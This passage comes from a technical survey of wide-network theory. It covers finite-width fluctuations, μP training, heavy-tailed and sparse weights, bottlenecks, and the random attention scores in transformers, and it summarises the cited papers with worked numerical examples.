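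These widths are within the range practitioners use. On CIFAR-5M, wide networks also agreed on individual test images throughout training, which is a stronger result than equal losses because two networks can have the same loss and make different mistakes.

The pre-activations are more direct evidence for the theory. In the last block of the residual networks, their distribution was Gaussian before training. After training it had shifted and was clearly not Gaussian, but it was nearly the same at all large widths. The infinite-width equations predict this combination because the backward signals that training adds to each input are not Gaussian. This agreement does not appear under the tangent-kernel parametrization.

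On ImageNet and text, networks of different widths agreed early in training and then diverged, the narrowest first, so the width needed for agreement grows with training time. To separate variance from bias, Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of several networks with different random starting weights, which removes the variance those weights cause. The averaged narrow networks still performed worse than a single wide one, so narrowness also shifts the average result, which is the bias. At small widths, the bias was much larger than the variance.

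The agreement was weaker when training reused the same data. On a fixed set of 200,000 images, the training loss did not converge with width even for the widest networks, though the bias and variance of the test performance still went to zero. The stand-in for the limit is therefore less reliable here.

### Variance and mean shift of order 1/n

*Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) explains both deviations by extending the authors' theory to finite width. In a network of width $n$, the probability density of a set of kernels and outputs $q$ is proportional to $e^{nS(q)}$ for some function $S$. For large $n$ this density has a sharp peak at the infinite-width solution, with a spread of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the variance over random starts is of order $1/n$. The averages of these quantities also shift by order $1/n$, because the peak is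 slightly lopsided and the quantities depend on one another nonlinearly. Averaging over many networks reduces the variance but does not remove the shift.

To test this, they trained 1,000 two-layer tanh networks of width 256 on a single example. The squared deviations from the limit fell as $1/n$, as predicted. The variance of the training error first rose and then went to zero as the networks fitted the example. On a test point the variance did not go to zero, but stronger feature learning reduced it.

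Finite-width effects grow with the number of training examples $P$. The error on each example fluctuates by order $1/\sqrt n$, so the variances of the errors sum to order $P/n$. In a two-layer linear model, the mean shift stayed at order $1/n$. The leading-order theory stops working once $P$ is comparable with the width $n$, which is also when the kernel matrix of a random network stops converging as a whole.

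The fluctuations accumulate over layers, as they do in random networks. In a four-layer linear network, strong feature learning increased the peak variance of the training error. But the kernels grew faster than their fluctuations, so their relative variance fell, and by that measure feature learning made them more self-averaging.

The theory describes realistic training less completely. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight convolutional networks at each of several widths on CIFAR-10. Averaging the outputs did not make narrow networks match wide ones, mainly because narrow networks learned more slowly. The learning speed changed in proportion to $1/n$ at large widths, but describing it below about 100 channels required a further correction of order $1/n^2$.

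### What newer proofs add

The correction for reused weights, which makes the limit hard to analyse, remains as the network widens but can disappear as it deepens. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) shows this for residual networks with $L$ layers, in which each layer adds to its input a term scaled by $1/\sqrt L$. Before training, weight reuse changes each backward signal by a mean squared amount of at most order $1/n$, whatever the depth. During training, each layer's correction is of order $1/L^2$ even at infinite width, compared with $1/L$ for the learned update. The corrections over all layers therefore add up to order $1/L$ and vanish as $L$ grows.

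They checked this on CIFAR-10 at width 128 by training networks whose backward pass started from an independent copy of the random weights. At moderate depth with the $1/\sqrt L$ scaling, their loss curves closely matched those of ordinary training. The curves did not match in deep networks without skip connections.

*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) gives an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ between μP networks and their infinite-width limit, and uses this to explain why networks of different widths train similarly. Practitioners can therefore tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that this reuse works; earlier explanations based on the infinite-width limit were conjectures. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026) notes that existing theories do not combine the errors from finite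 width, finite data and finite training time, and sets out to combine them.

### Outliers and the claim that trained layers stop averaging

All these results assume that the training time and the amount of data stay fixed or grow slowly as the network widens. Some researchers argue that strongly trained networks leave the self-averaging regime. Their evidence is that a few singular values of trained weight matrices are often much larger than the rest.

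The averaging theory also covers such outliers. Under μP, a single training step adds a matrix with entries $-\alpha\mathcal L'\,b_j\,\sigma_i/\sqrt n$, which has only one nonzero singular value, of order $\sqrt n$. The largest singular value of the random starting matrix is about $2\sqrt n$ for $c=1$, so a few steps in the same direction can produce an outlier at any width. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that under μP the overall size of the learned change (the root of its summed squared entries) stays within a constant factor of its largest singular value as the network widens. For a random matrix, the ratio of overall size to largest singular value is about $\sqrt n/2$, or 50 at width 10,000. Learning is thus concentrated in a few directions, but the kernels still converge. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's two-layer linear network, the final kernel has one enlarged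 direction, and the targets determine its size, which is the same for every random start.

Martin (2026) makes a stronger claim about trained networks. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* examines the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^\top W/N$, where $W$ is a layer's trained weight matrix with $N$ rows. In many well-trained networks, the density of the large eigenvalues falls roughly as $\lambda^{-p}$ with $p$ near 2. Martin hypothesizes that $p=2$ is the boundary between self-averaging and its failure, and that the best layers sit at this boundary.

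The argument for the boundary uses the average eigenvalue. If $n$ eigenvalues were independent draws from a power law that starts at 1, the largest would be of order $n^{1/(p-1)}$. For $p=2.5$ and $n=10{,}000$, it would be about 460, or 1.5% of the total. For $p=1.5$, both the largest eigenvalue and the total would be of order $n^2$, so a few eigenvalues would make up most of the average however large $n$ is. Martin also compares the layer to a magnet at its critical point, where fluctuations extend over the whole sample. If the comparison holds, many eigenvalues could fluctuate together, and their average would differ from one training run to the next.

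Martin describes a second route, through what the paper calls correlation traps. The test randomly shuffles all entries of a trained weight matrix, which destroys their learned arrangement but keeps their values. Random matrix theory predicts the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix, and any eigenvalue clearly above that prediction counts as a trap. Since the arrangement is now random, a trap must come from the values themselves, for example from a few extremely large weights or from a nonzero average weight. Extremely large weights would threaten averaging because single connections could dominate a neuron's input, but a nonzero average would not.

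The evidence consists of three kinds of measurement:

- A three-layer network trained for a very long time on a subset of MNIST. It fitted the training data after about $10^5$ steps and reached its best test accuracy at about $10^6$. The test accuracy then fell as traps appeared, and $p$ dropped below 2 later.
- Thirty trained MNIST networks with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, from six learning rates and five random starts each. Of the 60 fitted hidden layers, only three had $p$ below 2.
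- Fitted exponents for the layers of large open models, including GPT-OSS and Qwen2.5.

These measurements link the spectra to overfitting, but they do not directly test self-averaging. A direct test would train many networks from different random starts at several widths and check whether the relative variance between them stops shrinking as width grows. Martin does not vary the width. Networks whose spectra have a few dominant eigenvalues also need not differ from each other, since they could all have the same dominant eigenvalues, as in the linear example. Martin presents the boundary at $p=2$ as a hypothesis and states that the scaling argument does not prove a complete fixed point of training.

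However, the long MNIST run does not meet the conditions of the averaging theorems, because it reuses a small dataset for millions of steps at a fixed width. Vyas and colleagues found that networks of different widths agreed least in this kind of training, when they saw the same images many times.

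## Which connections allow averaging: convolutional, sparse, low-rank, narrow and heavy-tailed layers

In most of the networks so far, every neuron received input from the whole preceding layer, through weights of similar size. But networks in practice often apply one small filter across an image, leave out most connections, or pass the signal through a narrow layer. Some weights may also be far larger than the rest. The width of a layer then no longer determines how many terms an average contains.

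A different count does. Suppose that a neuron's input is a weighted average $\sum_i p_iX_i$ of independent terms with variance $v$, where the shares $p_i$ add up to 1. Its variance is $v\sum_ip_i^2$. With $n$ equal shares this is $v/n$, so it makes sense to call

$$n_{\rm eff}=\frac{1}{\sum_ip_i^2}$$

the effective number of terms. The average settles on a fixed value only if $n_{\rm eff}$ grows without limit.

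### Convolutional layers average over channels

A convolutional layer holds its activations in channels, each of which has one value per position in the image. A neuron belongs to one channel and one position. It receives input from a small patch of positions, often 3 × 3, in every channel of the previous layer. With $n$ channels and $1/n$ scaling, the neuron in channel $j$ at position $\mu$ computes

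$$h_{\ell,j,\mu}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\sum_{\nu}w_{\ell,ji,\nu}\,\sigma(h_{\ell-1,i,\mu+\nu}),$$

where $\nu$ runs over the nine offsets within the patch. The nine weights $w_{\ell,ji,\nu}$ form a filter, and the layer uses the same filter at every position.

The formula sums $9n$ terms, but only the number of channels grows as the network widens. Channels are also interchangeable, unlike positions, because each channel has its own filters drawn from the same distribution. The centre of a photograph differs systematically from its corners, and neighbouring positions hold similar values. In the limit, the expression for the input therefore no longer contains the sender's channel index $i$ but still contains the position $\mu$.

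Nguyen reaches the same conclusion by treating a channel's whole map of values as one neuron whose state is a vector. The sum over channels then has the same form as the sum over neurons in a fully connected network. He expects the same kind of limit as long as the number of channels goes to infinity while the image and filter sizes stay fixed. In the backward pass, a neuron receives signals from all $n$ channels of the next layer, at the nine positions whose patches contain it, and again only the sum over channels averages.

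Averaging over positions can still reduce the noise of a finite network if the positions hold different values. If every position of an image has the same colour, all positions of a channel hold the same number, so a layer with 100 channels and 64 positions contains 100 independent values, not 6,400. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, measured how much the kernel varies across 10,000 random networks. For such uniform images, it varied more in convolutional networks than in locally connected ones, whose separate filters for each position make the positions differ.

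Nguyen tested the limit of many channels on CIFAR-10 with eight-layer networks. Seven convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and ReLU reduced the image from 32 × 32 to 2 × 2 positions, and a fully connected layer produced the ten outputs. He trained networks with 100, 200, 400 and 800 channels per layer, so each middle layer had 90,000 weights in the smallest network and 5.76 million in the largest. The training curves agreed well, and more closely as the number of channels grew, but he again did not measure how fast the agreement improved.

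Nguyen's scaling did not make these networks trivial. The network with 400 channels reached a test error of about 27%. Other researchers had reported 30% for a similarly plain 259-layer convolutional network, whose starting weights had zero mean and a carefully chosen variance.

Nguyen's weights after the first layer started out independent with mean 1, which makes the middle layers of a fully connected network collapse. The same hand calculation gives a milder result for convolutions. In the limit, all channels of a middle layer hold the same map, but that map still has a separate value at each position. The second layer of Nguyen's network has 8 × 8 positions, so it passes on 64 numbers per image, while a collapsed fully connected layer passes on one. Between two collapsed convolutional layers, the full array of weights acts as a single 3 × 3 filter with nine adjustable numbers.

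### Sparse layers average over the in-degree

A neuron's in-degree $k$ is the number of connections into it. Suppose each neuron receives input from $k$ randomly chosen neurons of the previous layer, through independent weights, and divides the sum by $k$. The $k$ shares are equal, so the effective number of terms is $k$, and the input deviates from its mean by about $1/\sqrt k$, regardless of the width $n$.

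The earlier ReLU example, with weights of mean 1 under $1/k$ scaling and mean 0 under $1/\sqrt k$ scaling, illustrates this for $k=10$ and $k=1{,}000$. The last column uses the earlier backward example, in which all second-layer neurons are active.

| In-degree $k$ | Input, $1/k$ scaling (mean 0.399): standard deviation | Variance of a neuron's input, $1/\sqrt k$ scaling (mean 0.5): standard deviation | Excess kurtosis of the input, $1/\sqrt k$ scaling | Backward signal (mean 1): standard deviation |
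|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.290 | 0.354 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.063 |

At $k=10$, the input varies by 73% of its mean, even in a layer of a million neurons, because under $1/\sqrt k$ scaling each neuron averages the squared activations of only ten senders. The inputs therefore have noticeably heavier tails than a Gaussian, as measured by their kurtosis.

The backward signal depends on the out-degree, the number of connections that leave a neuron. If the next layer is equally wide and its neurons have randomly chosen inputs, the out-degree is $k$ on average but varies by about $\sqrt k$. This variation adds to the randomness of the weights. For the last column, we assume layers much wider than $k$ and divide the backward sum by the average out-degree.

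Sparse connections do not increase the covariance between the errors of different neurons. Two neurons in the same layer share $k^2/n$ senders on average. Under $1/k$ scaling, each shared sender contributes $0.341/k^2$ to the covariance of their inputs, so the covariance is $0.341/n$, the same as in a dense layer. Averages over a wide sparse layer therefore converge as $n$ grows, even at $k=10$.

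They converge to different values, though, because the average of a nonlinear function depends on the noise in its input. If each neuron squares its input, the layer's average activation is the input's squared mean plus its variance. That is 0.159 in a dense layer, 0.160 at $k=1{,}000$ and 0.243 at $k=10$. To describe a layer with a small in-degree, we need the full distribution of its inputs.

*Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Complex Systems on Sparse Directed Networks* (Metz, 2025) gives such a description for a related system, recurrent networks, whose $N$ units influence one another over time instead of passing signals through layers. Its equation describes one typical unit with a random in-degree $k$, $k$ random weights, and $k$ input histories drawn from the distribution of histories that typical units produce. The unit's own history must follow that same distribution. The equation is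 exact as $N\to\infty$ with the mean in-degree fixed, and it matched simulations of 4,000 units with a mean in-degree of 5.

Metz also finds that a large mean in-degree does not always restore the dense result. He lets $N$ go to infinity first and the mean in-degree second, so units have many inputs but connect to a vanishing fraction of the network. The behaviour still depends on how the ratio of in-degree to mean in-degree varies across units, and the dense result returns only if this ratio is 1 for every unit.

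For example, suppose the mean in-degree is 1,000. If the in-degrees follow a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation is about 3% of the mean, and this percentage shrinks toward zero as the mean grows. If they follow a geometric distribution, about 10% of the units have fewer than 100 inputs and about 14% have more than 2,000, and these proportions hardly change as the mean grows. In a layer with $1/k$ scaling, where $k$ is now the mean in-degree, a unit with a tenth of the mean number of inputs would receive 0.04 in the ReLU example, and one with twice the mean number would receive 0.80.

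In this case each sum averages, but to a value that depends on the neuron's in-degree. Dividing each sum by that in-degree would remove the difference in the forward pass, but not the differences in out-degree, which affect the backward pass. Some properties of Metz's networks do not depend on differences in degree. For example, when the couplings vary little, the mean in-degree at which the network becomes active is the same for Poisson and geometric in-degrees.

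### Block-sparse and low-rank weights

Engineers save memory and computing time by removing whole blocks of weights, or by replacing a weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices. Both methods make the matrix entries dependent, so the standard proofs of the Gaussian limit for random networks do not apply.

Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2023) prove in *Beyond IID Weights* that the limit still holds, with the usual kernel recursion, if each weight matrix after the first satisfies four conditions. Let $W$ be a weight matrix with one row per receiving neuron and one column for each of the $n$ sending neurons, with the factor $1/\sqrt n$ included in the weights.

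1. Shuffling the rows or the columns does not change the distribution of $W$.
2. The entries are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance $c/n$.
3. For any fixed numbers $a_j$, the eighth moment of $\sum_ja_jW_{ij}$ is a constant times $(\sum_ja_j^2)^4/n^4$, the size that independent Gaussian weights would give.
4. Take two weights that leave one sender and two that leave another. The average of their product, multiplied by $n^2/c^2$, approaches 1 if each pair leads to a single receiver, and 0 otherwise. Independent weights give the same values.

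The paper assumes that the first weight matrix has i.i.d. Gaussian entries, because the input dimension stays fixed and averaging over it cannot remove the effects of dependence between weights. As in the proof by Matthews and colleagues, the activation function may grow at most linearly and all hidden widths grow together. The paper proves the same result for convolutional networks, with channels in place of neurons. It leaves open whether all four conditions are necessary and covers only untrained networks.

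Nait Saada and colleagues satisfy the first condition for block-sparse weights by applying a fixed block pattern to independent weights and then shuffling the rows and columns at random. The third condition limits how sparse the matrix can be. With $k$ connections per neuron, a given weight is nonzero with probability $k/n$, and its variance when nonzero is of order $1/k$. Its eighth moment is therefore of order $1/(nk^3)$. If $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, this is of order $1/n^4$, as required. If $k$ stays fixed, the eighth moment is far too large, which is consistent with averaging failing at a fixed in-degree.

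The low-rank weights have the form $W=CP$, where the $r$ columns of $C$ are perpendicular unit vectors in random directions and $P$ has $r$ rows of independent entries. These weights satisfy the fourth condition when the rank $r$ grows in proportion to the size of the layer.

The simulations used 10,000 random seven-layer tanh networks for each of several weight distributions, at widths 3, 30 and 300. The low-rank matrices had rank $n/2$, and the blocks had size $n/5$. At width 30, the pre-activations already matched the predicted Gaussian closely, although the low-rank matrices had rank 15 and the blocks only six neurons. Matrices with perpendicular columns, which the theorem also covers, converged fastest.

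A layer of fixed rank fails the fourth condition. For independent weights with mean zero, the product of the four weights that connect two senders to two receivers averages to zero. A matrix of rank 1 has entries $W_{ij}=c_ip_j$, so this product is $c_1^2c_2^2p_1^2p_2^2$, which is never negative. At rank $r$, the average product is $1/r$ in the units of the fourth condition. It goes to zero as the rank grows, but widening the layer at a fixed rank does not reduce it.

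The matrix $P$ first reduces the activations of all $n$ senders to $r$ random numbers, and every receiver then combines the same $r$ numbers. Given the activations, the relative variance of the layer's mean squared pre-activation is $2/r$ for Gaussian $P$, at any width. Its relative standard deviation is 45% at rank 10 and 4.5% at rank 1,000. The backward pass uses the transpose of the same weight matrix, so it also reduces the signals of a whole layer to $r$ numbers.

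### Bottlenecks leave a shared random factor

A matrix of rank $r$ works like two weight matrices with a layer of $r$ linear neurons between them. Some networks contain a narrow layer, or bottleneck, by design. Autoencoders, for example, learn to compress their input by passing it through a few neurons and then reconstructing it.

Let a layer of fixed width $H$ lie between two wide layers. Under standard scaling, the wide layers before it give the $H$ neurons Gaussian inputs, as usual. But the next wide layer receives its kernel from only $H$ terms. For a single input, let the bottleneck neurons have standard normal pre-activations $z_i$ and ReLU activations, and let the following weights have variance 2. Each pre-activation $h_j$ in the next layer is then Gaussian with variance

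$$G=\frac2H\sum_{i=1}^H\max(z_i,0)^2,$$

which has mean 1 and variance $5/H$.

All $n$ neurons of the next layer share the same $G$. Given $G$ they are independent, but without that knowledge the squares of any two pre-activations have covariance $5/H$. The variance formula for correlated terms then gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_jh_j^2\Big)=\frac1n\Big(2+\frac{15}{H}\Big)+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\frac5H.$$

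At $n=10{,}000$ and $H=10$, the first part of the variance is 0.00035 and the second is 0.5. Widening the layer further reduces only the first part, so the mean square still has a standard deviation of 0.71 around its mean of 1. At $H=1{,}000$ the standard deviation would be 0.07.

A bottleneck of width $H$ limits averaging in both passes. Each neuron in the next layer sums only $H$ forward terms, and each neuron in the previous layer sums only $H$ backward terms. The same holds under $1/n$ scaling, where the bottleneck neurons receive a predictable input but the next layer averages over only $H$ of them.

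*Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle, 2020) proves that each part of the network between two bottlenecks approaches a Gaussian process as it widens, and that the whole network approaches the composition of these processes, in which one random function takes the output of another as its input. The proof is difficult because a later part receives random inputs that change as the earlier part widens. The later part must therefore converge uniformly over regions of inputs, not just at each fixed input.

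The outputs of such a network are uncorrelated but not independent. If one output is unusually large in magnitude, $G$ is probably large, and the other outputs probably are too. In the example, the correlation between the squares of two outputs is $5/(15+2H)$, or 0.14 at $H=10$. If two inputs are uncorrelated at the bottleneck, their squared outputs are also uncorrelated. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that widening the bottleneck restores the ordinary Gaussian process. This happens because the law of large numbers makes $G$ deterministic as $H$ grows.

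Wide layers after the bottleneck pass $G$ on rather than averaging it away. Their weights and biases determine whether the dependence on $G$ survives. According to the formula Agrawal and colleagues derive for ReLU, it survives at any depth if the weights amplify the signal slightly. If the weights shrink the signal, the random biases of each layer gradually drown it out.

### Does a random kernel help a network learn?

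Aitchison argues that infinitely wide Bayesian neural networks are limited by the loss of randomness in their kernels. Bayesian networks condition their random weights on the training data. Given the last hidden layer, the outputs form a Gaussian process with that layer's kernel. At infinite width the kernel has one definite value before any data arrive, so conditioning on data cannot change it. The network therefore cannot adapt its internal representation to the task, or carry over a representation learned on a large dataset to a smaller one.

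A network can learn the value of its kernel from data if the kernel is random. Suppose that the kernel $G$ at one input is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and that the network has 20 outputs, which are independent Gaussians with variance $G$ given $G$. If the observed mean square of the outputs is 1.5, the data are about 8,000 times as likely under $G=1.5$ as under $G=0.5$, so the posterior probability of $G=1.5$ is almost 1. If $G$ were fixed at 1, the data could not change it.

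For linear networks with $L$ hidden layers of width $N$, Aitchison finds that the variance of a kernel entry is proportional to $(L+1)/N$, so narrow, deep networks have the most flexible kernels. In a toy experiment, he used a small random linear network to generate 10 outputs for each of 20 inputs. Among two-layer Bayesian networks, those with as many hidden neurons as the generating network explained the data best. When he generated the outputs from altered inputs, so that no candidate network could be exactly right, performance still peaked at a finite width and declined at larger widths.

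Agrawal and colleagues found a similar pattern on three small datasets. They measured the likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the observed data before learning from them. The likelihood was highest with a bottleneck of 8 neurons for Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, 64 for Boston house prices and 1,024 for an artificial dataset of two interlocked rings. The rings result is weaker evidence for narrow layers, because fluctuations are already small at width 1,024.

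But a network can learn features without a random kernel. The μP networks in the previous section have deterministic kernels that change during training. In Aitchison's own analysis of linear networks, the representation also adapts to the targets at any width if training finds the single most probable setting of the weights. A wide network keeps its initial kernel only when we sample its weights from the Bayesian posterior. A ResNet that he trained by SGD on CIFAR-10 had a representation close to one determined by the class labels and far from the infinite-width prediction. This shows that real networks learn representations, but not that randomness in the kernel is the cause.

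Aitchison, Yang and Ober (2021), in *Deep kernel processes*, separate the amount of randomness from the width. They describe a layer of $N$ neurons as a deterministic transformation of the kernel $K$ followed by noise, which for the entry at inputs $x$ and $x'$ has variance

$$\frac1N\Big(K(x,x')^2+K(x,x)\,K(x',x')\Big).$$

They then replace the layer with a random matrix whose noise level is adjustable, so the data can determine how much flexibility each layer needs. This model outperformed both infinite Bayesian networks and deep Gaussian processes on fully connected benchmarks. Loría and Bhadra (2024), in *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights*, object that this noise is a design choice and does not arise from any infinitely wide network. They instead use weights with very heavy tails.

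### Heavy-tailed weights and stable laws

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a Gaussian. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *α-Stable Convergence of Heavy-Tailed Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, describe such weights by a tail exponent $\alpha$:

$$P(|W|>t)=t^{-\alpha}L(t).$$

Here $L$ is a function that varies slowly, such as a constant or a logarithm. If $\alpha>2$, the variance is finite and the central limit theorem applies, so a heavy tail alone does not prevent averaging. For example, weights with $\alpha=4$ have many more outliers than Gaussian weights, but their sums still become Gaussian. At $\alpha=2$ the limit is still Gaussian, though the sums may need slightly stronger scaling. If $\alpha<2$, the variance is infinite.

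For $n$ symmetric weights with tail index $\alpha<2$, the largest weight and the sum of all the weights are both of order $n^{1/\alpha}$, so dividing the sum by $\sqrt n$ is not enough. At $\alpha=1.5$ and $n=10{,}000$, $n^{1/\alpha}$ is about 464, while $\sqrt n$ is 100. When divided by $n^{1/\alpha}$, the sum approaches a stable distribution, which keeps its shape when independent copies are added. The Gaussian ($\alpha=2$) and the Cauchy distribution ($\alpha=1$) are both stable.

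A few weights dominate these sums. To count them, give each weight the share $p_i=W_i^2/\sum_jW_j^2$ of the total square. A short calculation with the tail exponent shows that the average of $\sum_ip_i^2$ tends to $1-\alpha/2$ as $n\to\infty$. The effective number of terms is therefore about

$$n_{\rm eff}\approx\frac{2}{2-\alpha},$$

which is 2 for $\alpha=1$, 4 for $\alpha=1.5$ and 20 for $\alpha=1.9$, at any large width. For Gaussian weights the same count gives $n/3$. The size of the largest single weight tells the same story. After scaling, the largest of 10,000 Gaussian weights of variance 1 is about 0.04, and it shrinks as the layer widens. For $\alpha=1.5$ and constant $L=1$, the largest scaled weight has a median of 1.28 at every large width.

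Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, extend this to deep networks with independent stable weights. Given the activations of layer $\ell-1$, each input to layer $\ell$ follows a stable distribution. Without biases and with weights of scale 1, its scale $s_\ell$ satisfies

$$s_\ell^{\alpha}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big|\sigma(h_{\ell-1,i})\big|^\alpha.$$

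This is the argument for Gaussian weights with the exponent 2 replaced by $\alpha$. The right-hand side is an equal-share average over the layer, so it converges to a fixed number. A few weights dominate each neuron's input, but they are different weights for each neuron, so the neurons become independent as the layer widens.

This requires the average of $|\sigma(h)|^\alpha$ to be finite. It is infinite for ReLU when both layers have the same $\alpha<2$, so Favaro and colleagues require an activation function that grows more slowly than its input. Jung and colleagues prove the limit for all symmetric independent weights that satisfy the tail condition, and they let $\alpha$ differ between layers. The average is finite even for ReLU if the earlier layer has the larger exponent.

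### When the receiving neurons share the large weights

With independent weights, each neuron has its own random kernel. Given the sizes of a neuron's incoming weights, the covariance between its inputs on two examples depends on a few senders, which differ from one receiver to the next. If all receivers depend on the same few senders, the whole layer shares the same randomness.

*Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Lee, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) gives each sending neuron $j$ a random variance $\lambda_j$ shared by all its outgoing weights, and requires that the sum of the $\lambda_j$ over the layer converges in distribution as the width grows. In a wide layer, the number of senders with a variance above a level $x>0$ is approximately Poisson. If the Poisson mean goes to zero for every $x$ in every layer, each weight becomes negligible and the limit is the usual Gaussian process.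 If not, the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes, with a random kernel that all outputs share.

In one of their examples, all the variances are finite. Each sender has variance 1 with probability $2/n$ and variance 0 otherwise, so the variances sum to 2 on average, the same total as if every sender had variance $2/n$. But only two senders are active on average, at any width, and with probability $e^{-2}$, about 14%, none are and the output is zero for every input. In the ReLU example, the kernel at a single input then has mean 1 and variance 3, whereas its variance would be $5/n$ if every sender had variance $2/n$.

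Random variances do not always have this effect. Lee and colleagues show that the inverse gamma prior, which others had proposed for Bayesian networks, gives the ordinary Gaussian limit. The horseshoe prior, a popular choice for sparse models, gives a random kernel and heavy-tailed outputs. When the kernel is random and no part of the total variance is spread evenly over negligible senders, we can remove a fixed fraction of the neurons, those with the smallest variances, and the change in the output goes to zero as the layer widens. With i.i.d. Gaussian weights the change does not go to zero, because all neurons contribute about equally.

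Loría and Bhadra multiply all the weights in each layer after the first by a single random scale, which follows a positive stable distribution with exponent $\alpha/2$. The rest of the sum averages over $n$ terms as usual, but the scale does not average out because each layer has only one. For $\alpha<2$, the kernel therefore stays random at infinite width. As $\alpha$ approaches 2, the scale tends to 1 and the kernel becomes deterministic.

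| Where the random scale sits | Receiving neurons in the limit | What stays random |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight separately, $\alpha<2$ | Independent | Each neuron's own kernel |
| Each sending neuron, some with lasting weight | Dependent | One kernel for the whole layer |
| Each layer | Dependent | One overall factor in the kernel |

Loría and Bhadra report better predictions than competing methods in simulations and on benchmark datasets. But their kernel is random in only a few ways. The data can adjust only one number per layer, apart from one scale for each input coordinate in the first layer. A kernel from a network with a bottleneck or a few dominant senders can vary in more ways, including which inputs are similar under the kernel.

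### Heavy tails in trained networks

These theorems describe random weights, so they apply to trained networks only if training produces similar weights. Lee and colleagues cite studies from 2019 to 2021 that found heavy tails and dependencies in trained weights. Heavy tails would prevent averaging only if the tail exponent $\alpha$ were below 2.

Martin's eigenvalue measurements in the previous section are only indirect evidence about averaging in heavy-tailed layers. If a matrix has independent entries with a small tail exponent $\alpha$, its largest eigenvalues are roughly the squares of its largest entries, so the eigenvalue density falls as $\lambda^{-p}$ with $p=1+\alpha/2$. Martin's proposed boundary for self-averaging, $p=2$, then corresponds to $\alpha=2$, where the variance of the weights becomes infinite.

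But trained weights are not independent, and an orderly arrangement of ordinary-sized weights can also produce large eigenvalues. Martin's shuffling test distinguishes this cause from extreme individual weights. In the long MNIST run, it detected correlation traps only as the test accuracy fell, so at least in that network, the heavy-tailed spectrum at peak accuracy came from the arrangement of the weights and not from a few extreme ones.

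## Attention layers: scores that do not average

A bottleneck passes a few random numbers to a whole layer, and widening that layer does not make them less random. Attention layers, which are central to the transformers behind today's language models, contain a similar bottleneck at any width. A small set of numbers, called scores, determines how an attention layer mixes its inputs. With random weights and the usual scaling, these scores do not converge to fixed values as the width grows.

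### How an attention layer works

The input is a sequence of $s$ tokens, for example words or parts of words. Each token $i$ is a vector $x^i$ with $n$ coordinates, where $n$ is the width. Three weight matrices turn this vector into a query $q^i=W^Qx^i$, a key $k^i=W^Kx^i$ and a value $v^i=W^Vx^i$. The score $p_{ij}$ is the dot product of token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key, divided by $\sqrt n$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and the output $y^i$ is the average of the values under these weights:

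$$p_{ij}=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^n q^i_\alpha k^j_\alpha,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{p_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{p_{il}}},\qquad y^i=\sum_{j=1}^sA_{ij}\,v^j.$$

One such set of three matrices is called a head. A layer usually has several heads, each with its own scores. It multiplies each head's output by one more matrix, $W^O$, and adds up the results. Designers usually give the vectors inside each of the $H$ heads a smaller dimension $n_H$, with $n=Hn_H$, and divide the dot product by $\sqrt{n_H}$. The original transformer had 8 heads of dimension 64, and GPT-3 had 96 heads of dimension 128 (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025, *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*).

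### Why the scores stay random

Suppose the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $1/n$, and the coordinates of each token have a mean square of 1. The coordinates of a query and a key are then independent standard normal variables. The product of a query coordinate and a key coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, so the score, a sum of $n$ such products divided by $\sqrt n$, has mean 0 and variance 1 at every width. Widening the layer only makes the score's distribution closer to Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of $6/n$, or about 0.09 for 64 coordinates.

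For two uncorrelated tokens, the scores $p_{11}$ and $p_{12}$ are independent in the limit, so their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The first token's weight on itself is $1/(1+e^{-(p_{11}-p_{12})})$, which ranges from about 0.20 to 0.80 when the difference is within one standard deviation of zero. In about a third of random networks, the weight falls outside that range.

An ordinary neuron's input under standard scaling is just as random, but a layer has $n$ such inputs, and the next layer averages over them. A head has only $s^2$ scores, and all $n$ coordinates of its output depend on the same ones. Given the weights, each coordinate of $y^1$ in the two-token example is Gaussian with variance

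$$G=A_{11}^2+A_{12}^2.$$

Given the attention scores, the variance $G$ of each output coordinate is 0.5 if the two tokens get equal weight and approaches 1 if one token gets all the weight. Over random draws of the scores, $G$ has a mean of 0.637 and a standard deviation of 0.127. The mean square of the $n$ output coordinates converges to $G$, so even with a million coordinates it varies between networks, with a standard deviation of about 20% of its mean.

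The backward pass runs through the same few numbers. Let $b_\alpha$ be the backward signals at the head's output for token 1, multiplied by $\sqrt n$ as in other networks with standard scaling. The derivative of the network's output with respect to the score $p_{1j}$ is then

$$\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^n b_\alpha\,A_{1j}\,\big(v^j_\alpha-y^1_\alpha\big).$$

At the start of training, this is another sum of zero-mean terms divided by $\sqrt n$, so it stays random as well. The backward signals also reach the values through the weights $A_{ij}$, so their kernels are random because the scores are.

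### Averages with a random limit

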